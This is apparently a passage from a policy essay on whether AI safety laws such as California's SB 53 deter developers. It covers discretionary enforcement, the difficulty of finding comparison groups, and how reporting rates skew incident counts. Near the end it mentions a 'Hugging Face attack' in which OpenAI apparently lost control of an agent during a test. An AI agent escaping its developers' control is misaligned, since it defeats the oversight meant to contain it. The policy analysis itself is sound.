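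If thezvi is right, Anthropic had no warning that helping users fix code would count as a violation, so the threat could not have deterred it. Other developers would also struggle to draw a lesson from the episode. They might become more cautious in general, decide that good relations with the White House matter more than good safeguards, or stop telling officials about weaknesses in their models.

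Rules can guide how officials use their discretion. The EU publishes the criteria for designating a model and lets the provider ask for a reassessment. California's proposed shutdown power includes a stated legal standard and court review. These rules slow officials down a little but give developers some idea of what will provoke a response. A compute threshold can also help with the most basic problem of discretion, which is that officials can't judge a model they don't know exists.

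### Judging deterrence without a comparison group

To measure whether SB 53 deterred anything, a researcher would need to compare the developers it covered with similar ones it did not, and there are hardly any of those. The leading American companies all operate in California, and most also sell in Europe. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will mainly cover companies that already have similar duties in California, so comparing their behaviour before and after that date will reveal little about deterrence.

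Several companies also published safety frameworks before any of these laws required them. A framework that appears after January 2026 may be a response to SB 53, or the company may have written it anyway. Commercial pressure, bad publicity and the Hugging Face attack also influenced developers in the same year.

Incident counts don't reliably show whether a reporting law deters incidents, because the law also changes how many get reported. Suppose there are 80 serious incidents a year and companies report 10% of them, so the state receives reports of 8. A stricter law then deters half the incidents and raises the reporting rate to 80%. The state now receives reports of 32, four times as many as before, and someone who looked only at the reports would conclude that the law had made things worse. California could face this problem if it adopts the wider reporting rules its experts recommend.

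The Hugging Face attack is also only weak evidence that the threat of punishment failed, because SB 53 did not forbid OpenAI to run the test or threaten a specific penalty for losing control of an agent. The law mainly requires companies to disclose information, and Ziosi describes its purpose as generating evidence about AI risks so that governments can make better policy. Judged by that purpose, the law has a more serious fault than failing to deter the attack, because its duty to report did not cover one of the most informative incidents of the year.
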